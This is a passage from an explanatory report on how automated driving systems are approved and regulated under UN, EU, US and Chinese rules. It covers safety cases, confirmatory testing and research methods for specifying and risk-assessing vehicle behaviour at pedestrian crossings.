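A manufacturer must operate a safety management system, which is its organised way of finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks throughout a product's life. Independent auditors examine this system periodically. The draft guidance covers matters such as safety policy, chain of responsibility, training plans and channels of communication. Auditors can find out whether an engineer who discovers a hazard can report it to someone with the power to delay a launch, but they can't show that the car brakes for a child. The audit matters because the software will change after approval, and the authority has to rely on the company to check those changes properly.

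The safety case covers a particular automated feature. The manufacturer must support its claims with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and must show that its simulations are credible. Authorities review the case and may order demonstrations, audits or further tests of their own. The vehicle must also have a data recorder, as UN News reported, so that investigators can examine what the system did around a safety-relevant event.

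UL 4600, the voluntary standard for safety cases, lists topics that a safety case has to address, along with common pitfalls in safety arguments. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular driving tests. An assessor independent of the development team checks whether the case covers the topics and whether the evidence supports the claims. UL 4600 also requires developers to attach measurable indicators to their claims, so that they notice when events on the road contradict one. For example, a developer who claims that the car rarely brakes hard without cause has to define how often "rarely" is and count how often the car does it.

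A safety case can fail even if every statement in it is true, because the evidence may be about something other than the claim. An assessor therefore has to ask, for each step, what else must be true for the conclusion to follow and whether anyone has checked it.

The scope of a safety argument also matters. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, describes the context in which a manufacturer has to make that argument. One of its two views treats personal transport as a service of which the automated vehicle is one part. On this view, a safety case that covers only the car's driving might omit the risk that a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path.

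### One traffic rule, from wording to decision

Regulation 185 requires the vehicle to obey traffic law but can't list the traffic laws of every country. A manufacturer that wants to sell its car in Germany has to find the relevant German rules, interpret them and show that the car follows them. One of these rules covers the pedestrian crossing from the earlier example. The manufacturer's overall claim might be that the car gives way at marked crossings whenever the law requires it to. The table shows an invented argument for this claim, with a flaw that an assessor might find in each part.

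| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified every rule on crossings that applies in the ODD | A legal review | The review omits crossings where a police officer is directing traffic |
| The specification interprets the rules correctly | A definition of a person who is about to cross, with reasons | The definition covers only people within a metre of the kerb |
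| The car detects the crossing and the person | Track and road tests in rain and at dusk | No test has a parked van hiding the kerb |
| The car gives way to a person it has detected | 2,000 simulated approaches without a failure | None of the simulated pedestrians is a running child |
| The car will still comply if the law changes | A procedure for reviewing new laws | Nobody at the company is responsible for the procedure |

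With 95% confidence, 2,000 simulated approaches without a failure mean that the failure rate is below 0.15%, if the simulated approaches resemble real ones. But if the simulator gave the planning software the true position of every pedestrian, the result supports only the fourth claim, not the third.

The assessor starts with the manufacturer's documents. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. In this example, the assessor would notice that the definition of a person about to cross leaves out a child running from a garden gate, and would ask the company to change the specification or explain the omission.

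Next, the authority can run confirmatory tests. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the car fails to give way in at most one of every 1,000 approaches, and the authority stages 20 approaches on a track. If the car gives way every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, so the test does little to confirm the manufacturer's figure. A single failure is much stronger evidence against the claim, because a car that met it would have only a 2% chance of failing even once in 20 representative approaches. Confirmatory tests can expose false claims, but they can't replace the manufacturer's own evidence.

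Assessors will often prefer difficult approaches to representative ones, for example with the van in place. If the car failed, the manufacturer would have to explain why it missed the situation in its safety case or treated it as acceptable, even though the failure would not disprove an average figure. The authority can then approve the vehicle, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The manufacturer can also change the car or narrow its ODD and submit a new argument.

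Approval is harder for cars that cross borders. In its feedback on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, said that an audit alone was not enough to verify compliance with another country's traffic rules. It wanted tests in real traffic in that country, as well as physical tests of whether the car recognises the border and adapts.

The same concern applies to Regulation 185, because countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether paragraph 17 of the draft, on the competence of approval authorities, also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs. A French authority, for example, might therefore have to rely on a German authority's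 judgement of how well a car complies with French law.

### Requirements that the assessment does not match

An assessor who works through section 8 will not check exactly what sections 6 and 7 require, as the United Kingdom pointed out in a paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, and others do not map directly onto each other. The paper gives examples of problematic differences in wording.

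If section 6 required the car to obey a police officer's signals but section 8 did not mention them, the manufacturer would still have to comply. However, one authority might test compliance by staging an encounter with an officer on a test track, while another might accept a paragraph in the safety case. Conversely, if section 8 asked for evidence about something that sections 6 and 7 did not require, a manufacturer without that evidence could reply that it had broken no rule.

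The ETSC found a similar problem in the draft EU rules, which required the vehicle to anticipate danger but did not explicitly include anticipation in the assessment. A car with the same weakness as performance model 1 in Regulation 157 might therefore pass the listed tests.

An assessor can still examine a requirement that has no assessment provision of its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), summarising the GTR proposal, notes that the safety case has to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, so an assessor can always ask about a missing item. The risk is that authorities will ask about different items, and a manufacturer may be free to choose the authority that asks about the fewest.

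The British paper raises the options of keeping section 8 as it is, aligning it with the requirements, simplifying it, removing it or merging it into other sections. Removing it would end the contradictions but leave assessors with less direction. Aligning it would take longer but would give assessors a stated way to check each requirement. A new working group will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 to consider changes to both regulations, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, expected such revisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

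### What the guidance document can do

The draft guidance document covers both regulations. It is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements, suggest suitable evidence, and make different authorities apply the rules in the same way. An earlier draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, put the regulatory text in tables beside explanations and examples.

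The guidance introduces no new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. It can explain what "unreasonable disruption" means but can't add a requirement that is missing from section 6. An authority would therefore have trouble rejecting a vehicle solely because the manufacturer ignored a recommendation in the guidance.

The drafters discussed nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July 2026. The World Forum will not vote on the revised guidance before March 2027. If Regulation 185 enters into force in January, authorities may therefore receive applications about two months before the guidance is final. In separate workshops, which began on 15 October, authorities can compare how they interpret the rules as they start to apply them.

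A proposed change to paragraph 7.3.2.14 of the draft shows how hard it is to agree on numbers. The paragraph concerns whether a manufacturer has tested the fallback response sufficiently. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed removing references to user numbers and statistical methods for judging sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The revised guidance encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify how many it tested. This suits a rule that has to cover both a motorway feature and a city taxi, whose fallback scenarios differ greatly. But it also removes a common method for deciding whether a manufacturer needs 15 test users or 150.

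### What the June vote changed in law

The World Forum voted on both texts on 24 June 2026, but they fall under different treaties and the vote had different effects.

Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, so it remained a draft after the vote. The six-month objection period began on 30 July and is still running in December 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as the effective date, which is correct unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

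The regulation will not bind every party when it enters into force. The United Nations notification quotes two exceptions from the agreement, for parties that have objected to the regulation and for parties that have agreed to the text but given notice that they will not begin applying it on that date. Other parties have to provide for it in their national or regional approval systems. Unusually, Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals.

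GTR 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The June vote established it as a global technical regulation immediately, but manufacturers have no duty to follow it until a country writes it into domestic law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin a process for incorporating all or part of the text. A party that decides it can't do so must tell the World Forum why in writing. Countries may also adopt stricter rules. The text is designed to work both where an authority approves vehicles before sale and where manufacturers certify their own.

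### The European Union, the United States and China

The European Union had binding rules for automated driving before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. It combines performance requirements and tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it also gives parameters for relevant traffic scenarios, criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers them, and criteria for assessing simulation results.

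Some of the EU requirements were as loosely worded as the UN's. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) examined an early text under which the system had to manage "all normal driving situations reasonably expected in the ODD" and leave "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front. Both phrases have to be interpreted before anyone can test a system against them. The European Commission (2025) published a guide to interpreting the regulation, with contributions from its Joint Research Centre. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval framework soon after the World Forum adopted it.

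In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and violations afterwards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A rule that asks for a convincing safety case would fit poorly into this system, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

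NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible topics, which include the safety case, safety management, the behaviours a system should be capable of, compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions, and driving through roadworks. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. It will accept comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend the deadline. A company could ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but NHTSA could still act against a vehicle with a dangerous defect.

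Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China's national standard would build on GTR 26, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stronger rules on training and informing users. China published the mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

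The UN rules and the Chinese standard differ on what a Level 3 system must do when the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The UN rules require the car to reach a mitigated risk condition but let the manufacturer choose the manoeuvre. The Chinese standard requires the system to be able to change lanes. The car must try to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A system that can only brake in its lane might pass in Europe, if the authority accepts the manufacturer's argument, but would not meet the Chinese requirement.

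| Rules | Who decides whether the vehicle complies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority, before sale | Objection period still running |
| GTR 26 | Depends on the country that adopts it | Established, but without direct effect on manufacturers |
| EU 2022/1426 | An approval authority, before sale | In force |
| US federal standards | The manufacturer certifies, and NHTSA can investigate later | In force, with no federal standard specifically for an ADS |
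| China's GB 44721:2026 | The Chinese authorities | Published, and applies from July 2027 |

### Safety cases or fixed tests?

Regulators could instead specify a set of driving tests and approve every car that passes. For the crossing, they might place an adult dummy half a metre from the kerb, run the car towards it at 40 km/h on a dry road, and require it to stop. Every manufacturer would face the same test, and a consumer group or a rival company could repeat it. After a crash, investigators could check whether the car met the standard without interpreting hundreds of pages of argument.

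However, a developer can tune a car to a test known in advance. A car that stops for the dummy might not stop for a person in a wheelchair, or at 50 km/h. The authority can make such tuning harder by varying the speed and position at random, but it can vary only the things it has thought of. A fixed list that suits a motorway feature would also be of little use for assessing a taxi that drives only in one city.

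The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run the states' driver and vehicle agencies, supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive design standards in its comments on the draft GTR, because performance-based requirements focus on what the system must accomplish. A safety case also makes the engineers who know the car best responsible for finding dangerous situations. They can examine weaknesses in their own camera or software that a regulator writing a general test could not know about.

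A safety case gives the manufacturer more influence over the result, because the company chooses the claims, the measures and most of the evidence. Consumer Reports warned that, without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This risk is greatest under self-certification, as in the United States, where no authority has to read the case before the car goes on sale. Consumer Reports asked for objective criteria for comparison with a human driver and independent verification of the manufacturer's claims.

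It also found public support for fixed tests. In its 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to others as well as a human would, and another 20% supported it somewhat. Detection is a good candidate for a standard test because the assessor can put a known object in a known place and record whether the car responds, though the survey does not show that such a test would predict crashes.

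Performance requirements and fixed tests are also compatible. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid the collision but leaves the manufacturer free to use cameras, radar or any other technology. China has gone further with traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 evaluation criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. Such a list is easier to audit than a general promise to obey the law, but someone has to keep it up to date and decide what the car should do when two rules conflict.

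The strongest arrangement would use fixed tests to reject cars that lack basic abilities and a safety case to cover everything the tests omit. The EU rules already combine the two. Regulation 185 allows confirmatory tests, but an authority with few engineers may struggle to design good ones or to challenge a large manufacturer's analysis. A small common set of tests would help such authorities compare results across manufacturers, even if passing it were not enough for approval.

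## What do the standards leave the developer to specify?

Someone has to decide what the car should do before a fixed test or a safety case can be used to assess it. For the pedestrian crossing, the manufacturer decides this in its behaviour specification. ISO 21448 makes the manufacturer responsible for the quality of that specification but gives no method for writing it.

### Where the standards stop

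Three demands in ISO 21448 make sense only if there is a written description of the car's behaviour. Developers have to find insufficiencies in the specification, evaluate hazards that arise when the car does exactly what the specification says (Clause 10.1), and keep the specification and design traceable, so that a reviewer can follow each requirement back to the reason for it (Clause 5.3). Salem and colleagues argue that, to meet these demands, developers need a formal process for specifying behaviour.

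Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that the standard refers to no method for dealing with specification insufficiencies, such as a definition of "pedestrian about to cross" that leaves out running children. It does have general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies, such as a camera that misses pedestrians at dusk.

ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from 2020, came closer to addressing this problem. The contents list published by DIN includes the capability to "create a collision-free and lawful driving plan". According to Salem and colleagues' account of the report, some traffic rules, such as the meaning of a stop sign, apply directly in many situations, but developers may have to interpret others.

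ISO's replacement for the report, ISO/TS 5083, contains requirements and example solutions. One example describes a feature through its capabilities, but most of the examples are in non-binding annexes. No heading in the document's main part mentions traffic rules or the specification of behaviour, yet its definitions depend on such a specification. For instance, it defines a failure as a "deviation from an intended behaviour" caused by a fault, and nobody can recognise a deviation until someone has stated the intended behaviour.

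Nolte and colleagues note that the process in ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also begins only after developers have analysed the safety of the whole system and written requirements for it.

SAE International's white paper *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (June 2026) proposes a way to turn traffic rules, which often contain subjective terms, into requirements that engineers can test. Industry was still working on a common method when the paper appeared.

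### Decisions a developer cannot avoid

Some of the decisions left to the developer concern the meaning of legal terms. Section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation obliges drivers to give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing, but it does not define a foreseeable intention. Lawyers interpret such terms using commentaries and court decisions. Salem and colleagues warn that these interpretations will not always be as precise as answers in the natural sciences. The vagueness is useful because it lets courts apply an old rule to new situations, but a developer needs a working definition before any court has ruled on the case.

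Needs can also conflict. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) describes a car whose lane is blocked while the lane across a solid line is free. The general rule forbids crossing the line, but developers could decide that the car may cross it here and justify the decision by the German law on necessity. Courts or ethics councils might judge the justification only afterwards, so the developers need a record of their reasons.

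Developers also have to make assumptions about what other road users will do. IEEE 2846 covers how they may move, but a limit on how fast a pedestrian can walk is not enough to predict whether the person at the kerb will step out. Finally, developers have to specify the conditions under which each rule applies. In Germany, a pedestrian crossing is valid only in a built-up area and only with the right markings, so developers have to decide what the car does when snow covers those markings.

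A short requirement can contain all of these decisions. Someone who writes "Stop if a pedestrian is within a metre of the kerb at a marked crossing" treats closeness to the kerb as intention to cross, puts the pedestrian's time ahead of the passengers', assumes that nobody further away will run into the road, and limits the rule to marked crossings. An engineer reading this sees only a distance and a place, and cannot tell which choices the writer made deliberately.

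### The Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis

Salem and colleagues developed the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis to make such choices visible. It distinguishes norm behaviour from target behaviour. Norm behaviour is what law, society and ethics demand of a car across all situations, such as "give way to pedestrians at crossings". These demands can be vague or contradict each other. Developers interpret them and resolve the conflicts to specify target behaviour, which is what the car shall do in a particular scenario, such as "keep the lane and stop before this crossing when these conditions hold".

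**Step 1: analyse the sources.** The team chooses documents that express what people expect of the car, together with accepted methods for interpreting them. In Germany, the sources would include the traffic code, legal commentaries and court decisions. The team then treats each scenario as a German lawyer would treat a case:

- The premise asks a neutral question, such as which duties the driver has.
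- The definition lists the relevant rules and the facts that must hold for each rule to apply.
- The subsumption compares the scenario with those facts.
- The result answers the question.

In the second step, the team builds a formal model by translating the analysis into two ontologies, which are vocabularies of things and relations that software can reason about. Salem, Haber and colleagues give the example that if a vehicle is in a lane and the lane is part of a road, then the vehicle is on the road. Software can draw this conclusion only if someone has written the rule.

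The first ontology describes the surroundings, including lanes, signs and road users. The second connects them to the car's behaviour and contains facts, legal sources, the car's mission and the manoeuvres it can choose from, such as staying in its lane while stopping or driving at its desired speed. A grid of twelve zones links the two ontologies, covering the car's own position and the areas around it. The team places each object in a zone and writes if-then rules that lead from objects to facts and from facts to manoeuvres.

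The third step is to check the result. A program called a reasoner applies the rules to the scenario, derives everything that follows and checks for contradictions. If the result is wrong, the team corrects the rules, the ontologies or the analysis of the sources, whichever caused the error. A specification without contradictions may still be wrong, so experts have to judge whether the derived manoeuvre satisfies the original needs.

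The reasoner can't check whether the specification is complete. The languages that Salem and colleagues use follow an "open world" assumption, which means that a statement missing from the model may be true or false. If cyclists are missing from the model, the reasoner will not infer that there are none, but it will not flag the omission either.

### The crossing, worked through

Salem and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In scenario A, a pedestrian steps straight onto the marked crossing as the automated car approaches. In scenario B, the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the crossing.

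The premise is the question of which duties section 26 of the traffic code gives the driver. The definition includes the duty to give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use the crossing. It also draws on an administrative guideline, under which lines on the road (sign 293) mark a crossing and a blue sign (sign 350) indicates one. In the subsumption, the team notes that both signs are present in both scenarios and that the pedestrian is near the crossing. It then assumes that being near the crossing signals an intention to cross. The result is that in both A and B the driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

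The formal version has four main rules, given here in ordinary language.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lines on the road are in the second zone straight ahead | The car has detected the lines |
| 2 | The car has detected the lines and the blue sign, and is near the crossing | There is a valid pedestrian crossing |
| 3 | There is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it | The pedestrian intends to cross |
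| 4 | The pedestrian intends to cross | The car keeps its lane and stops |

In scenario A, the reasoner infers from the rules that stopping is the only compliant manoeuvre. In scenario B, the pedestrian stands in a different zone, so the model does not classify them as near the crossing. Rule 3 then does not apply, the reasoner infers no intention to cross, and the car continues at its desired speed until it hits the pedestrian.

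The rules were consistent in both scenarios, and the legal analysis correctly concluded for both that the driver must be ready to stop. The team introduced the error when it turned the word "near" into a zone on the grid. A reviewer who checked only the legal reasoning or only the logic would have missed it.

Salem and colleagues repaired the specification by removing the exact location from the fact, so that a pedestrian's presence anywhere near the crossing was enough to infer an intention to cross. They cite German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. The car now stops in scenario B, but it also stops for every pedestrian standing on the pavement close to a crossing.

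The first two rows below are scenarios A and B, and the last two are added cases that show the drawback of the repair.

| Pedestrian | Wants to cross? | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing, about to use it | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Between the car and the crossing, about to step out | Yes | Drive on | Stop |
| At the crossing, waiting for a bus | No | Stop | Stop |
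| Between the car and the crossing, talking to a friend | No | Drive on | Stop |

Each set of rules gives the right answer in two of the four cases. The repaired rules are still better, because a needless stop is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian. But they do not specify when the car may drive on, so if the bus is late, the car could wait at the crossing until the bus comes. That would conflict with UN Regulation 185, which requires an automated vehicle not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. The reasoner could not report this conflict, because the team had modelled only the rule on crossings.

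Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture to the description in a later version. This could distinguish a pedestrian about to step out from one talking to a friend, but the developers would then have to decide which postures indicate an intention to cross.

Another decision in Rule 2 is to require the car to detect both the lines and the blue sign, although the guideline, as Salem and colleagues summarise it, calls only the lines obligatory. If a parked lorry hides the sign, the rule does not establish a valid crossing, so the car has no reason to stop. The developers could accept the lines alone, but the car might then stop at old markings that were never removed. Because the rule is explicit, a lawyer can object to it before anyone builds the car.

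### How far the evidence goes

Salem and colleagues conclude that writing down the assumptions helped them find and repair the insufficiency. The example supports the claim about repair well, because once the car had hit the pedestrian in the model, the team could trace the rules back to a single assumption about position, change it and see the effect in both scenarios. The support for discovery is weaker, because the researchers chose scenario B themselves and used the method to show that the rules failed there. They also did not compare the method with a simpler procedure, such as asking a second team to find counterexamples to a plain-language requirement.

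Salem and colleagues begin their paper with nine requirements for a good behaviour specification and judge that their method meets five: the specification comes explicitly from people's needs, is consistent, refers to a consistent model of the surroundings, contains only relevant details and does not presume a technical solution. They did not test how well it adapts to changing needs or technical limits, and they did not derive the capabilities the car would need. They assessed manoeuvres only qualitatively and worked only with functional scenarios, which have no speeds or distances, so a rule at this level can require the car to stop but can't specify how early it must brake.

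The biggest open question is whether the approach scales. The example covers one section of one country's traffic code and two scenarios that differ in the pedestrian's position. Engineers enter the objects for each scenario by hand, and the reasoner can't detect a pedestrian placed in the wrong zone. It also derives many redundant statements that someone has to sort through. Ten yes-or-no facts about a crossing, such as whether the pedestrian is a child or a van blocks the view, allow 1,024 combinations. One rule can cover many of them, but experts still have to check that it gives sensible results for them all.

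More general rules would reduce the number of cases to model, but they would also hide the assumptions the method is supposed to expose. Salem and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generality and traceability and leave it to future research. They add that other model-based engineering methods also require a lot of manual work, so only a trial in real development could show whether theirs requires more. They hope that a simpler modelling language, from which software could generate parts of the ontology, will reduce the effort.

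Lawyers may have a more basic objection because, according to Salem and colleagues, German legal scholarship does not generally accept that the law can be formalised at all. Salem and colleagues therefore do not claim that a car following their rules complies with the law, only that others can trace and challenge the interpretation behind its behaviour. They criticise methods that translate traffic rules directly into temporal logic or rank them in "rulebooks", because the formulas do not record why the developers read the law as they did.

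The team also drew diagrams with the facts as boxes and the rules as arrows between them. It found that legal experts could use these diagrams to check the model and suggest missing facts. For systems engineers, the team converted the same content into a standard type of engineering diagram, which no longer showed how one fact led to another.

### From measurements to facts

The facts and rules in this method come from the Phenomenon-Signal Model, which Beck, Salem and colleagues developed to analyse the flow of information in traffic (*Phenomenon-Signal Model*, 2022). They ask which signals an automated car has to receive, interpret or send to drive safely and lawfully. They start from an idea in the philosopher Edmund Husserl's work on perception, that information acquires meaning through what the receiver already knows. An experienced driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow knows they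 are about to lose the right of way, while someone who has never seen a traffic light would see only a change of colour.

No sensor can measure a legal fact such as "this person intends to cross" directly. Beck and colleagues compare the problem to a thermometer, which shows temperature through a change in the density of a material. They propose a chain with several links:

1. The car takes measurements, such as the position and movement of an object.
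2. One or more measurements establish an indicator, an observable property of the surroundings.
3. One or more indicators establish a fact.
4. Rules of the form "if these facts hold, then..." lead to an action, a prediction or another step in processing the information.

The order in which the car recognises the indicators can matter, so the mathematical version of the model represents them as sequences. For example, a person who looks at the car and then steps back from the kerb may have decided to wait, while one who steps back and then looks at the car may be about to try again.

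Applying the model to the crossing shows more precisely where the error in scenario B lies. The rule "if a pedestrian intends to cross, stop" was sound, but position was the only indicator of intention, and the team had defined it too narrowly. Better indicators might include posture, gaze direction or speed of approach to the kerb. Each needs a measurement the car can make, so the model also gives engineers a first list of what the car must be able to perceive.

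Beck and colleagues aim to describe the building blocks of a specification and do not claim to have finished one. Their example keeps the car's goal fixed, and they do not examine in detail how the car predicts what others will do. Salem and colleagues add that the model lacks guidance on deriving facts and rules from the needs of the people affected, which they try to supply with the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis. With either method, the developer cannot tell from the order of the rules how much harm a wrong rule could do.

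### Attaching risk to a requirement

The Risk Management Core is a process in which developers estimate the risk of harm from a car's behaviour, compare it with an acceptance criterion, and change the behaviour until the risk is low enough. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues designed it because ISO 26262 handles risk implicitly. The standard assigns each hazard a safety level and prescribes measures for it, without stating how much risk the measures remove or how much may remain. Engineers working on driver assistance could rely on experience and on the driver as a backup, but automated driving has no established set of measures that everyone accepts as sufficient.

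Applied to a behaviour specification, the process has two rounds. Let T be the behaviour that the specification prescribes and H the behaviour that can cause harm. The first round covers T ∩ H, harmful behaviour that the specification itself prescribes. Driving on in scenario B belongs here. The second round covers H \ T, harmful departures from the specification, such as failing to stop in scenario A because the camera missed the pedestrian. The car is acceptable if

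r(T ∩ H) + r(H \ T) < r_acc,

where r is the estimated risk and r_acc the risk that society accepts. The formula treats risk as a single number, although the paper acknowledges that several kinds of risk may need separate comparisons.

Dealing with T ∩ H first saves effort, because better sensors would only help the car follow a harmful instruction more reliably. If developers cannot feasibly change the behaviour, they can take other measures, such as removing certain crossings from the operational design domain (ODD).

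Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues illustrate the first round with an imaginary fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin. Each van drives 22 hours a day, so the fleet drives about eight million hours a year. They assume that each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crossings every year and that one in 3,000 near misses is fatal. The fleet would then kill one pedestrian a year, a rate of

1 / (8 × 10⁶) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

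The acceptance criterion is that automated driving must be safer than human driving. Berlin recorded one pedestrian death at a crossing of this kind between 2006 and 2011. Human drivers cover about 8.6 billion kilometres a year in the city at an average of 24 km/h, or about 359 million hours. (The paper prints millions of kilometres, but its figure for the hours requires billions.) The human rate is therefore

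(1/6) / (3.59 × 10⁸) = 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour.

The vans exceed this by a factor of about 270, so the developers have to reduce the risk. The paper sets the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users at crossings, and derives the requirement that if the car detects a crossing, it must reliably detect whether pedestrians intend to cross.

The comparison can be used to define "reliably" numerically, though the paper does not do this. The new requirement must prevent at least 99.6% of the deaths to bring the vans down to the human rate. Engineers then have to consider both how much risk a measure removes when it works and how often it works, which the paper calls its safety integrity. A measure that prevents 99.9% of the deaths when it works, but works only 99% of the time, prevents 98.9% overall, which is not enough. The requirement also applies only after the car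 has detected the crossing, so if the blue sign is hidden, the car could again be under no requirement to look for pedestrians.

The fleet figures are invented to demonstrate the method, and the verdict depends heavily on them. If one in a million near misses were fatal instead of one in 3,000, the vans would be slightly safer than human drivers. The human figure is also uncertain because it rests on a single death. At 95% confidence, the true average could be as high as about 5.6 deaths in six years, but even then the vans would be almost 50 times as dangerous as human drivers. A real developer would therefore learn more by measuring near misses and their outcomes than by refining the Berlin statistics.

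Quantifying the gap also does not make the set of scenarios complete. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues note that after the repair, the hazardous event effectively no longer occurs in their catalogue, which contains two scenarios. They say the process needs a scenario catalogue and valid acceptance criteria as inputs, and that society still has to negotiate those criteria. They also leave open how to combine different kinds of harm, such as injuries and property damage.

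### Attempts to join the methods

In 2025, Nolte and colleagues, including co-authors from MAN, Mercedes-Benz, Infineon and Deutsche Bahn, combined several of these ideas. They recommend analysing hazards in terms of behaviour first, regardless of whether a fault, a weak sensor, a machine-learning error or a bad specification would cause them. Specialists can then look for causes in their own areas while working from the same safety goal.

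Nolte and colleagues call their approach a starting point and say that a comprehensive version, fully connected to the needs of artificial intelligence, does not yet exist. They add that safety engineers and machine-learning specialists will not use ontologies in their daily work if they first have to learn a new description language, so someone has to build accessible tools. They call for further research and standardisation of methods for defining behaviour.

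In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road for Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Irvine and colleagues express traffic rules in a more readable format, a restricted form of ordinary language, and test it on some of the rules in Britain's Highway Code and in the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. A lawyer can read these rules without training in logic. Salem and colleagues agree that this format helps trace a rule to its source, but argue that adding a formal, machine-checkable version would make tracing easier still.

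### Should a standard prescribe the behaviour?

Those who defend leaving these details to the developer can point to differences in traffic law. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development* describes a "significant diversity of traffic regulations, controls, custom" facing developers who want their products to work across the country. Traffic law also differs between members of the European Union. An ISO definition of when a pedestrian intends to cross might conflict with a national court's ruling, which would prevail. The definition could also be out of date within a few years if cars became better at recognising posture.

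The variety of technology is a weaker argument for leaving behaviour to the developer. Salem and colleagues require a behaviour specification to be independent of the technical solution, and "stop for a person who is about to cross" makes sense whether the car uses cameras or radar. Technical limits matter when developers refine the requirement, since a heavy truck has to begin braking earlier than a small car, but a standard can still state what both vehicles should achieve.

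Critics can reply that the standards' silence lets developers set the test they have to pass. A manufacturer chooses the legal sources, defines "near", selects the scenarios and then checks the car against the result. Under the EU's rules for automated vehicles, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues quote them, the manufacturer also "shall define the acceptance criteria". With the original crossing rules, a car could pass every conformity test and still hit the pedestrian in scenario B.

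Different interpretations can also be dangerous when cars that follow them share the road. Suppose one company uses the original crossing rules and another uses the repaired ones. Both specifications are consistent and traceable, but only the second company's cars stop for people who cross just before the markings. Pedestrians who get used to those cars may step out in front of one of the first company's, which does not stop. Neither company would find this hazard by examining only its own specification.

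Outside checks on the manufacturer's interpretation are limited. An approval authority can question that interpretation if it notices the problem. Under German product liability law, a car is defective in design if an average user can't use it safely for its intended purpose. This gives companies a financial reason to choose carefully, but a liability case usually begins after someone has been hurt.

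Because laws differ between countries, ISO has good reason not to define a pedestrian's intention, but it could still require developers to show how they defined it. A standard could require a record of each rule's source, the chosen interpretation, the assumptions about other people, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the scenarios used to try to make it fail. Authorities in Germany and Japan could then judge the same kind of record by their own laws. Manufacturers could still choose different rules, but a reviewer could see how they differed.

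A US Department of Transportation playbook describes how interested parties could create a voluntary specification for recording and sharing data on traffic regulations, and later hand it to a standards organisation. Companies would not each have to collect the same rules, but developers would still have to interpret the vague ones.

Singapore Standards' *TR 68-1:2021* (2021) goes further and addresses the behaviour itself. It gives rules for how automated vehicles should behave, including how they interact with other vehicles, and covers the interpretation of signs, markings and signals. It also covers rules that can't be transferred directly from human drivers and the limits of what automated vehicles can do. It can be this specific because it has to fit only one country's traffic law. But it proposes that a separate rulebook be developed for situations in which the rules conflict.

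## How is compliance with traffic rules measured?

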